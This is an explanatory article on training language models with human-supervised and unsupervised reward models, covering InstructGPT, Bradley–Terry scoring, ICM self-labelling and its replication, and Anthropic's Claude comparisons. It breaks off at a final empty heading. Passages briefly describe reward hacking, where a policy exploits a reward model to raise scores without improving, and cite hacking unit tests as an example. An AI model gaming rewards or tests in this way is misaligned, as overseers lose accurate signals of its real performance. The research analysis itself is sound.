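# Training language models with unsupervised and human-supervised reward models

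## What is a reward model, and where can its labels come from?

A reward model scores answers. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Chat assistants need something like this because no formula defines a helpful or harmless reply. The labels usually come from people, who compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick. Since 2025, several research groups have trained reward models without human labels for the task and used them to train language models. How well that can work depends on what the human labels were contributing.

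### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a list of similar questions, because web pages contain both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps. Much of the later work broadly follows these steps.

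First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The last step was reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model being trained, answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated it to raise the scores that the reward model gave its answers. The third set had no human labels, since the reward model judged the answers in place of the contractors.

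The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's original training. Unsupervised reward models extend this idea to judging answers. If a base model already has the ability to write a good answer, it may also have much of what it takes to tell a good answer from a bad one.

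### From comparisons to scores

Labellers compare answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer on its own. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that a labeller will pick A about 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction. Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues needed a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' own written answers average 0.

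To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for the whole answer. They then train it on pairs in which one answer is "chosen" and the other "rejected". The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller picked A and 1.70 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average loss by raising the score of the labeller's pick relative to the other score. In this example, a label that contradicts the current scores affects them about four and a half times as strongly as one that confirms them (0.82 against 0.18). This helps training correct the model's mistakes, but it also makes wrong labels damaging.

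Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. This method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a reward model on human preferences with the same loss, starting from a 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. It reports that a single pass over the data worked better than longer training.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

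An episode is one answer that the policy generates, which the reward model scores and the algorithm uses for training. A run may take hundreds of thousands of them. Throughout, the policy trains against an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and with enough episodes it can arrive at answers that raise the score without being any better. The name for this is reward hacking. The usual precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm maximizes the average of

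r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name "KL penalty".

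Suppose β is 0.1. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. Answer A would have to become about 3.3 million times as probable to lose its whole 1.5-point lead over answer B. Probabilities multiply along a text, so an answer of a little over 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) becomes that much more probable if each token becomes only 5% more probable.

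The algorithm also needs a measure of whether a given score is good for that prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the advantage of an answer as a measure of how good it is relative to the average. PPO trains a second large network, the value model, to estimate the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't need a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the policy, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get that answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and answers with below-average rewards less probable.

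A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This tests a reward model with little compute, but the test is lenient because the policy doesn't go through the thousands of updates in which it could learn to exploit the reward model's weak points.

### Where the labels come from

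Human-supervised and unsupervised reward models are both learned, and they can share an architecture, a loss function and a place in training. They differ in the source of their labels, meaning who or what decided which answer was better. Neither the loss nor the training loop requires this to be a person. The sources below are ordered roughly from the most direct human judgement to the least.

Human-supervised reward models learn from **expert or crowd labels**, which are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the noise does not come only from hired labellers.

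If every comparison had a right answer and all labellers erred independently and equally often, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73) and that about one label in six was wrong. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from some of their contractors. The models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' with 69.6%, which is close to how often two contractors agree.

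A labelling question does not always have a right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that labels reflect. A better source of labels could remove the errors that fatigue causes, but people would still disagree about values if a machine did the labelling, and its labels would match only one side's view.

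There is evidence for several of these causes. People do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, and in only 17 of 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if many pairs are nearly tied. Instructions matter too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images and text, rewrote its guidance for annotators, and the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons then rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Some questions are also easier than others. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels that language models made under human guidance matched the original human labels on 87% of uncontroversial comparisons and 77% of subjective ones.

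**An existing assistant, itself trained on human feedback,** can compare the responses and supply the labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a 2022 project that combined a model's labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. Nobody labels the new pairs by hand, but human judgement still influences the labels through the assistant's training. Such labels are more uniform than human ones. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between different language models exceeded 90% on a sample where agreement between people was nearly 80%. But models with similar training may share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

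**Checked answers.** In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. Training can use the result directly as a reward, called a verifiable reward, without a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* instead trained a reward model on labels from such checks. The model gives graded scores, so training can reinforce some answers more strongly than others, whereas a simple rule gives every correct answer the same reward. These labels may not require a person to look at the answers, but they still depend on solutions that somebody supplied.

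**Labels a base model gives itself.** *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) has a base model label a set of comparisons by searching for labels that it can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's own probabilities, and trains a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution and not only the final answer. The probabilities are those the model gives to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each line of the solution.

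**The structure of raw text.** *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts passages of mathematical web text in two. It treats the true continuation of each opening as the chosen answer and the continuations of other openings as rejected answers. It then trains the reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that keeps the scores from growing too large. No model judges the answers, and the labels cost almost nothing.

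### What "unsupervised" leaves in human hands

A reward model is called "unsupervised" when its labels don't come from people, but people can still shape the rest of its training. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model for a general assistant on 5,000 pairs of answers with no human labels. People still wrote the sentence that defined the task, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", chose which prompts and answers to include, and imposed the rule that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. Wen and colleagues add that someone must still check whether the model interprets the description as its writers intended. Without contractors' labels to show case by case what "helpful" means, its meaning has to come from that single sentence and whatever the base model absorbed from its training text.

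Human judgement can also enter through the starting model. Gadetsky and colleagues built their reward model on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They argue that the method still counts as unsupervised because that earlier training included no labels for individual reasoning steps. That is fair as far as step labels go, but it does not show that a base model could have done the same. The solutions they trained on also came from PRM800K, a collection that people had assembled for training such reward models, with its labels removed. Fan and colleagues started from two Llama base models and two instruction-tuned Qwen models. The Llama runs are better evidence of what a model can learn from raw text, since earlier human feedback may explain part of the Qwen results, but even in the Llama runs somebody had selected the mathematical pages from the web.

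*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in which human intent still shapes the objectives, initial data, tools and safety constraints, but people do less of the recurring work of judging each answer. On this view, what matters is how much human judgement a method needs per unit of training, and nearly all methods, if not all, need some.

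### Two kinds of efficiency, and final quality

Calling one reward model "more efficient" than another can mean two different things. Label efficiency, which saves people's time, is how good a reward model becomes for a given number of human labels. Episode efficiency, which saves computation, is how much the policy improves for a given number of reinforcement-learning episodes. Neither determines how good the final policy is. A reward model could need no human labels and produce quick early gains, but the policy could then learn to exploit it and stop improving.

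Wen and colleagues report results on all three measures, and the results are mixed. On a benchmark for reward models, their unsupervised model using 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, when both started from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model trained on human labels for 5,000 pairs scored higher than the unsupervised one. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy improved faster against the unsupervised reward model, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. After 250,000 episodes each, the two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with the unsupervised reward model scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

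## How can a base model label preference data by itself?

Wen and colleagues used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to label the training pairs for their unsupervised reward model. If a base model has already learned concepts such as correctness and harmlessness from its training text, labels that all follow one of those concepts should be easier for it to predict than labels that follow no concept. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

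Each item is a claim that the model labels True or False. For a preference pair, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and the reversed claim is a separate item. In one pair, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle. Response A says that one is attached, and response B describes how a sudoku grid works. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word serve as its judgement.

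### The score

ICM gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels)

To compute the term for item xᵢ, the algorithm puts the other items into the prompt with their labels, adds xᵢ without its label, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the current label yᵢ. This is few-shot prompting, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. (Zero-shot prompting gives it no examples.)

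Labelling every example True scores very well on mutual predictability, because a model that sees only True labels in its prompt will confidently predict True for the next example. To prevent this, I(D) counts logical contradictions among the labels. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be True, and exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must be True. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

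Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

There are 16 ways to label them. Requiring opposite labels within each pair leaves four. Two of these mix standards, for example by ranking honesty above lying but hacking tests above correct code, so the label on one pair is a poor guide to the label on the other. Of the remaining two, one ranks honesty above lying and correct code above hacking tests, and the other reverses both rankings. Both follow a simple pattern, and only the meaning of "harmless", which the base model has to supply, distinguishes them.

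The original example has no numbers, so the table below uses made-up probabilities to show the arithmetic. It sets α = 50, the value that Wen and colleagues start with.

| Labels for x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
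| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The intended labels score much higher than the other consistent ones, but labelling everything True scores higher still. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so two contradictions subtract only 4 points, while α multiplies even a small gain in predictability by 50. Real probabilities would differ, but maximizing U(D) alone did leave many contradictions in the labels. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

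### The search and the repairs

Two thousand items have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so no algorithm can try them all. ICM borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts changes for the worse often at first and rarely later, so that it doesn't get stuck with the first passable solution.

The search starts with eight randomly chosen items, which get random labels. With no labelled examples at all, the model had too little context to understand the task and did little better than chance. Starting with a random or zero-shot label on every item often trapped the search in a bad solution. Eight examples are enough to show the model what the task looks like, and few enough for later steps to correct. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

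1. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that are logically tied to labelled ones get extra weight, for example 100 times the usual.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other current labels.
3. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest U(D).
4. Compare U(D) with its value before step 2. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).

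The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), where n is the iteration number. Each new label adds a negative term to P(D), so it raises the score only if it makes other labels easier to predict. When α is 50, a label with probability 0.9 that leaves the other probabilities unchanged lowers U(D) by about 5.3 points. The search keeps such a label 59% of the time in the first iteration and less than 2% of the time in the thousandth. This may be why a large α tended to give better labels but made the search reject many of them. When the search was too slow, Wen and colleagues lowered α to 20 or 30, without consulting any golden labels.

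The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Suppose several wrong labels agree with one another and a correct new label contradicts them. If the algorithm compared scores first, it would probably reject the new label. Because it repairs first, it may change the old labels instead.

In a trial with 128 items, the search needed 2.0 to 3.9 iterations per item, depending on the dataset. The labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights).

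On one benchmark, starting the search with eight random labels led to about the same average accuracy as starting with eight correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately. Without the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every preference pair the same label. This seldom happened on questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy fell only moderately.

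### The scalable version

ICM in this form needs all the labelled items to fit into one prompt. When Wen and colleagues announced the method in June 2025, they said it could not handle long inputs. A single example from a production assistant's data can run to thousands of tokens. The search is also slow because it labels one item at a time.

The scalable version replaces prompting with fine-tuning. It begins with the base model's zero-shot labels for the whole dataset and splits the data at random into equal parts, or folds. With five folds, it trains five copies of the model, each on four folds, and each copy relabels the fold it did not train on. The new labels in a fold thus depend on the labels outside it, which approximates predicting each label from all the others. Logically related items stay in the same fold. Otherwise a copy could learn that A is better than B and label the reversed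 claim correctly without comparing A and B.

The algorithm also repairs labels more simply. Within each group of related items, it finds the one on which the model is most confident and makes the other labels agree with it. It then merges the folds, trains the model on the new labels and starts another round. In the algorithm as Wen and colleagues print it, each later round continues from this model, which has trained on every fold. Only the first round's predictions therefore come from models that have never seen labels for the fold they are labeling.

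The two versions differ in more than speed. The scalable one has no annealing, never computes U(D), and has no step for rejecting a label. It also begins with zero-shot labels for every example, a starting point that often trapped the original search. The reward model for the Claude assistant came from the scalable version, so the smaller tests of the original search are only indirect evidence about it.

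### Results on three classification tests

Wen and colleagues tested the original search on three public datasets with base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and the task was to mark solutions written by language models as correct or incorrect. The golden labels covered the reasoning as well as the final answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps against GSM8K's own solutions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the task was to judge candidate answers. Alpaca contains user queries with two responses each, and the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless one.

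For each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model on ICM's labels and another on the dataset's own labels, then tested both on separate items. They also tried labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, taking a majority vote over ten answers per item. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Llama model | Training items | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
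|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8B | 2,560 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 2,560 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 70B | 2,048 | 65.5 (one person per pair) | 65.2 | 68.0 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within about one percentage point of golden labels. On TruthfulQA it needed a large model to do this, and fell moderately short with the 8B model. The Alpaca comparison is different because one person labelled each training pair, while the test labels were majority votes among four people. ICM therefore beat single, noisy human judgements at predicting a human consensus, but it might not have beaten training labels made as carefully as the test labels. All three Alpaca figures are also low, given that guessing would score 50%.

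The researchers thought their results looked too good and suspected that golden labels had leaked into training. They repeated the runs from a file with the labels removed, and one researcher replicated the findings with different code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also considered whether Llama had seen the benchmarks in pretraining, but its zero-shot accuracy of 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA made this less likely.

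Another possible explanation was that the models tolerate wrong labels. To test this, Wen and colleagues made labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the errors placed at random, and used both sets as examples in prompts. ICM's labels did substantially better on every dataset. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. ICM's mistakes presumably follow a pattern, such as accepting every solution that looks tidy. A model can still learn most of the task from labels with patterned mistakes, whereas random mistakes make the task harder to infer. The control shows that the usefulness of labels depends on more than their accuracy. It doesn't show that ICM's search is needed to find good labels, because any labels based on the model's own predictions would have patterned mistakes.

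### Do simpler methods work as well?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM account for its performance. Using the same datasets and similar settings, it measured how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels each part recovered. If zero-shot accuracy is 50% and golden labels give 70%, a method that reaches 68% recovers 90% of the gap.

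Prompts with two randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the model can still learn the format and the kind of question from the examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of prompting with golden labels, so prompting on Alpaca is a poor test of label quality. Label quality mattered more on GSM8K, where random labels levelled off at about 61% accuracy and golden labels reached about 68%.

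Two more techniques, bootstrapping and logical consistency, closed most of the remaining gap. In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next. The team used zero-shot predictions, eight at a time, as examples to label new items, then put 128 of the resulting labels into the final prompts. They also made the labels logically consistent. For each mathematics problem, for instance, they marked the highest-scoring solution and any others with the same answer as True, and the rest as False. If no solution scored above zero, they marked them all False.

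| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Preferring the most confident predictions, which might mimic how ICM rejects doubtful labels, added little after several rounds. Even bootstrapping was nearly unnecessary for fine-tuning on GSM8K and Alpaca, because zero-shot predictions, once made consistent, did almost as well as golden labels.

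None of these methods computes mutual predictability, but this does not make it irrelevant. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping may increase it indirectly, because each round chooses labels that are probable given earlier ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make the connection precise. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

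χ(D) = Σₙ log P(yₙ | xₙ, the earlier items and their labels)

ICM's P(D) has the same form, except that it conditions each label on all the others, not only the earlier ones. If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, χ(D) is the log-probability of the whole set of labels, and the order of the items doesn't matter. Qiu and colleagues prove that a simple form of bootstrapping approximately samples sets of labels in proportion to their probability. The approximation gets worse if one wants the most coherent set rather than a typical coherent one, so an explicit search might still help. On these benchmarks, though, a search had little room to improve on the simple method.

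ICM's search also takes a lot of compute. Each iteration computes P(D) at least once, which takes one run of the model for every labelled item. Labelling n items therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs, or about 33,000 for 256 items and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labelling 256 items with the 70B model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four H200 processors. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

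### Problems with the original results

The official ICM code did not reproduce the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 items. On another dataset, where the task is to guess an author's gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. ICM's developers confirmed that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told the replication team that they had run into similar trouble. Stopping the search at the peak would not be a fair fix, because finding the peak requires golden labels.

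As a result, the re-examination had to compare its simple methods with ICM's published figures instead of new runs. This comparison is probably unfair to ICM, because the original prompts ended with a stray space that the re-examination removed for its simple methods. Llama models rarely see a space token followed by a separate word token in their training text. After "The capital of France is" the model continues with Paris, but if a space is added at the end, it continues with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space helped zero-shot prompting a little and prompting with random labels more.

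TruthfulQA has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues say the rule for this dataset forbids two different answers from both being True. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use requires the model to give the same label to all answers to a question that share a golden label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so they must get the same label. If the model confidently labels London False, the rule gives the other three the correct label too. The four answers also contradict one another, so even a model without any information about cities could assign "all True" a low probability.

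Golden labels thus leaked into a method meant to use none, so the 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA is not a clean unsupervised result. The leak probably doesn't explain all of that accuracy, since removing the consistency rule lowered it only moderately. The re-examination kept the rule for comparison, so its TruthfulQA figures have the same flaw.

The amount of data also mattered. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training examples as the original tests used. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten points. Most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes over the data. Keeping the labels fixed from the start prevented the collapse but brought no gain from the extra data. This is probably because a few thousand labels mostly show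 the model which of its abilities to use, while tens of thousands of golden labels also teach it something new, which its own labels can't do. The team did not test ICM at the larger size. It might hold up better, but its labels also come only from what the base model already knows.

### What is left of the original claim

Wen and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to the re-examination. Its last author, Fabien Roger, is also an author of the revised ICM paper. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher mentoring the follow-up work said they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating the project, found that consistency mattered much more.

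The closest thing to an answer is *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, June 2026), by a group that includes Shi Feng, another author of the original. They had Llama 3.1 70B label survey answers according to how a given country or political group would respond. They then used these labels as examples in prompts for the instruction-tuned version of the model and tested it on other questions. ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on a survey of 13 countries and 81.9% on an American survey, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for golden labels. Labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors did about eight points worse on both surveys.

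These runs show that the search can work outside the original experiments. Mahbub and colleagues describe repeating the search from several random starts and keeping the highest-scoring labels. This requires no golden labels and may have prevented the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw. A weak base model was still a problem. With the open OLMo-3 7B model, ICM's examples made results worse than zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets. However, their control, like the earlier one, uses random errors, and they did not compare ICM with bootstrapping. The main objection, that a method using much less compute does about as well, therefore stands.

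The surviving part of the claim is that a base model can label a couple of thousand items well enough to replace golden labels on tasks like these. Simpler methods have now confirmed this, at least on GSM8K and Alpaca. But the conditions are easy, because about as many items are True as False, every item has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than the one being labeled. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, tested bootstrapping and several other methods, but not ICM, under harder conditions. When each GSM8K prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points. On a set of political statements, bootstrapped labels followed political leaning more closely than truth, even when the prompt was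 about truth. ICM could fail in the same way, because labels that follow political leaning are also mutually predictable.

The doubts about the annealing search matter less for reward models, because the scalable version that produced the Claude reward model doesn't use that search. It makes the model's predictions consistent, trains on them and predicts again, which is close to the bootstrapping with consistency that the re-examination found effective. The finding about size matters more, because the 5,000 pairs in that experiment are much closer to 2,000 than to 30,000. Developers who can afford tens of thousands of good human labels may see a larger gap.

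## How did assistants trained on the two kinds of reward model compare?

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two kinds of reward model directly by training an assistant against each, since good labels don't guarantee a good assistant. They used data from Anthropic's production training and ran the comparison twice, with different models and different results.

Wen and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 11 June 2025. In its experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant trained against the unsupervised reward model outperformed the one trained against the human-supervised reward model. A later revision replaces that experiment with a longer one using Claude 4 Sonnet, in which the two assistants performed equally well. In the first abstract, both the unsupervised reward model and its assistant beat their human-supervised counterparts, but in the revised abstract the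 assistant matches its counterpart on average. Their June blog post still describes an assistant that "outperforms a similarly trained human-supervised baseline", so readers who see this claim elsewhere may want to check which version it comes from.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku after 20,000 episodes

Anthropic had trained the publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku on a large set of human-labeled preference comparisons. Wen and colleagues used nearly 400,000 of these comparisons to train two reward models, one with the human labels and one without.

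Labelling the whole set with ICM was impractical because ICM takes n²/2 runs of the model for n items, which would have meant at least 80 billion runs. The researchers instead used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons, about 1.5% of the total, with the question "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?" as the task description. They trained an initial reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and then trained the final reward model. Nearly all of the "unsupervised" labels therefore came from the initial reward model, and any systematic mistake in the first 6,000 could spread to the rest.

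The RewardBench benchmark tests whether a reward model gives a higher score to whichever of two answers to a prompt is marked as better. The unsupervised model did so for 75.0% of prompts and the human-supervised model for 72.2%. The human-supervised model was a fairly strong baseline, since a reward model trained on the same human labels did much better than one trained on the public Alpaca data.

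The researchers trained two copies of the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes, one against each reward model. They then compared the two assistants' answers using a third reward model, which Anthropic had used to train the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons.

The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-supervised baseline. If these win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the unsupervised assistant's 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points over the baseline, and the released model's 92% to a lead of 2.44. The unsupervised assistant would then be about a sixth of the way from the baseline to the released model, and would lose to that model about 88% of the time. Wen and colleagues expected such a gap because the released model had trained for much longer, on much more data and against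 a stronger reward model. The experiment compares the unsupervised assistant with the baseline at an early stage of training, and their order could change later.

Both reward models were also handicapped by starting from Claude 3 Haiku, an older model than the one they were used to train. The researchers call this an oversight. It may have hurt the human-supervised reward model more, because a weak model may not learn everything in careful labels. The reward-model tests in the revision are consistent with this explanation, since with 5,000 pairs, human labels did slightly worse than ICM's labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but better with Claude 4 Sonnet.

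### Claude 4 Sonnet after 250,000 episodes

The second experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet for both the reward models and the policies, which removed the mismatch. The researchers built 5,000 preference pairs and labelled them with the scalable version of ICM. For the baseline, they trained a second reward model on the same pairs with production-quality human labels. They then trained each policy for 250,000 episodes on a mix of mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks.

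| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reward models built on | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference pairs | nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes per policy | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model | a Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| Measure | head-to-head win rate | scores on RewardBench prompts |
| Result for the unsupervised side | won 60% | tied on average |

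Both experiments use RewardBench, but the revision uses it differently in each. The researchers measured the reward models' accuracy against the benchmark's golden labels. To evaluate the assistants, they used only the prompts. Each assistant wrote its own answers, and the Opus reward model scored them. An assistant's "mathematics" score therefore measures how highly the Opus reward model rated its answers to mathematical prompts, not the share of problems it solved. The code score is also a rating, and the researchers don't report having run the programs.

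The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained with the unsupervised reward model did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, so the two would not be equally suited to a programming tool.

The tie does not necessarily contradict the earlier win, because a win rate doesn't measure margins. An assistant that wins 60% of comparisons by 0.2 points and loses the other 40% by 0.3 has an average lead of zero. The mix of prompts also matters, because an assistant that is stronger in chat and weaker in mathematics would win more often on a test made up mostly of chat. The first version does not specify which prompts it used.

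The paper also doesn't give the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a result of 60% would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000, it would be about 3 points. That margin accounts only for the choice of prompts, and reinforcement learning can also produce different results when only the random seed changes. The researchers averaged their smaller classification tests over three runs, but they don't describe repeating either assistant experiment. There appears to be only one run for each kind of reward model, so a modest gap in any single category could be luck.

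The human labels in the revision were production-grade in quality, but there were only 5,000 of them, about an eightieth of the number in the first experiment. The unsupervised assistant tied with one whose reward model was trained on this small, carefully labelled dataset. That doesn't show that an unsupervised reward model would match one trained on all the data a large developer has. On simpler tasks, Shrivastava and colleagues found that golden labels began to outperform their self-labelling methods at around 30,000 examples.

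### Why mathematics and code came out lower

The researchers suspect that human labels are of higher quality on "crisp reasoning tasks", where an answer is right or wrong. This is plausible because a programmer who runs two pieces of code learns which one works, and the label then contains something the base model may not know. When people compare two chat replies, there is often no such fact to learn.

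The reward-model tests support the explanation for mathematics. The revision describes eight reward models, one for each combination of two Claude models, two dataset sizes and two sources of labels. On a hard mathematics test, most did little better than chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

However, the same model also reached 66% on Chat Hard, RewardBench's set of difficult chat comparisons, where most of the others were again near chance. If its advantage in judging mathematics explains the better results in mathematics, its advantage on Chat Hard should have improved results in that category too. But Chat Hard is one of the two categories in which the policy trained against the unsupervised reward model learned 2.5 times as fast.

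At least two explanations could reconcile these results. RewardBench's pairs are fixed, and the hard ones may differ subtly, while the answers a policy produces during training may differ in more obvious ways. A reward model could therefore fail the hard pairs and still rank the policy's answers well. Alternatively, the Opus judge may base its scores for chat answers on different qualities than RewardBench's labels do. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, label quality alone does not account for the whole pattern.

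The task description may also have played a part. Asking which output is more helpful, harmless and honest closely fits chat and safety, but with two programs it could lead the model to favour the clearer explanation over the code that runs. ICM nearly matched golden labels on GSM8K, where the task was explicitly to judge correctness, but those problems are easy, which could explain the contrast just as well. Running ICM on the mathematics and code pairs with "Output A is more correct than Output B" would test whether the wording matters, with little extra work.

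A weakness in mathematics and code also matters less than one in chat would, because developers can often use verifiable rewards in those two areas and use the reward model only for prompts whose responses can't be checked that way. Neither experiment included this combination.

### What "2.5 times as fast" could mean

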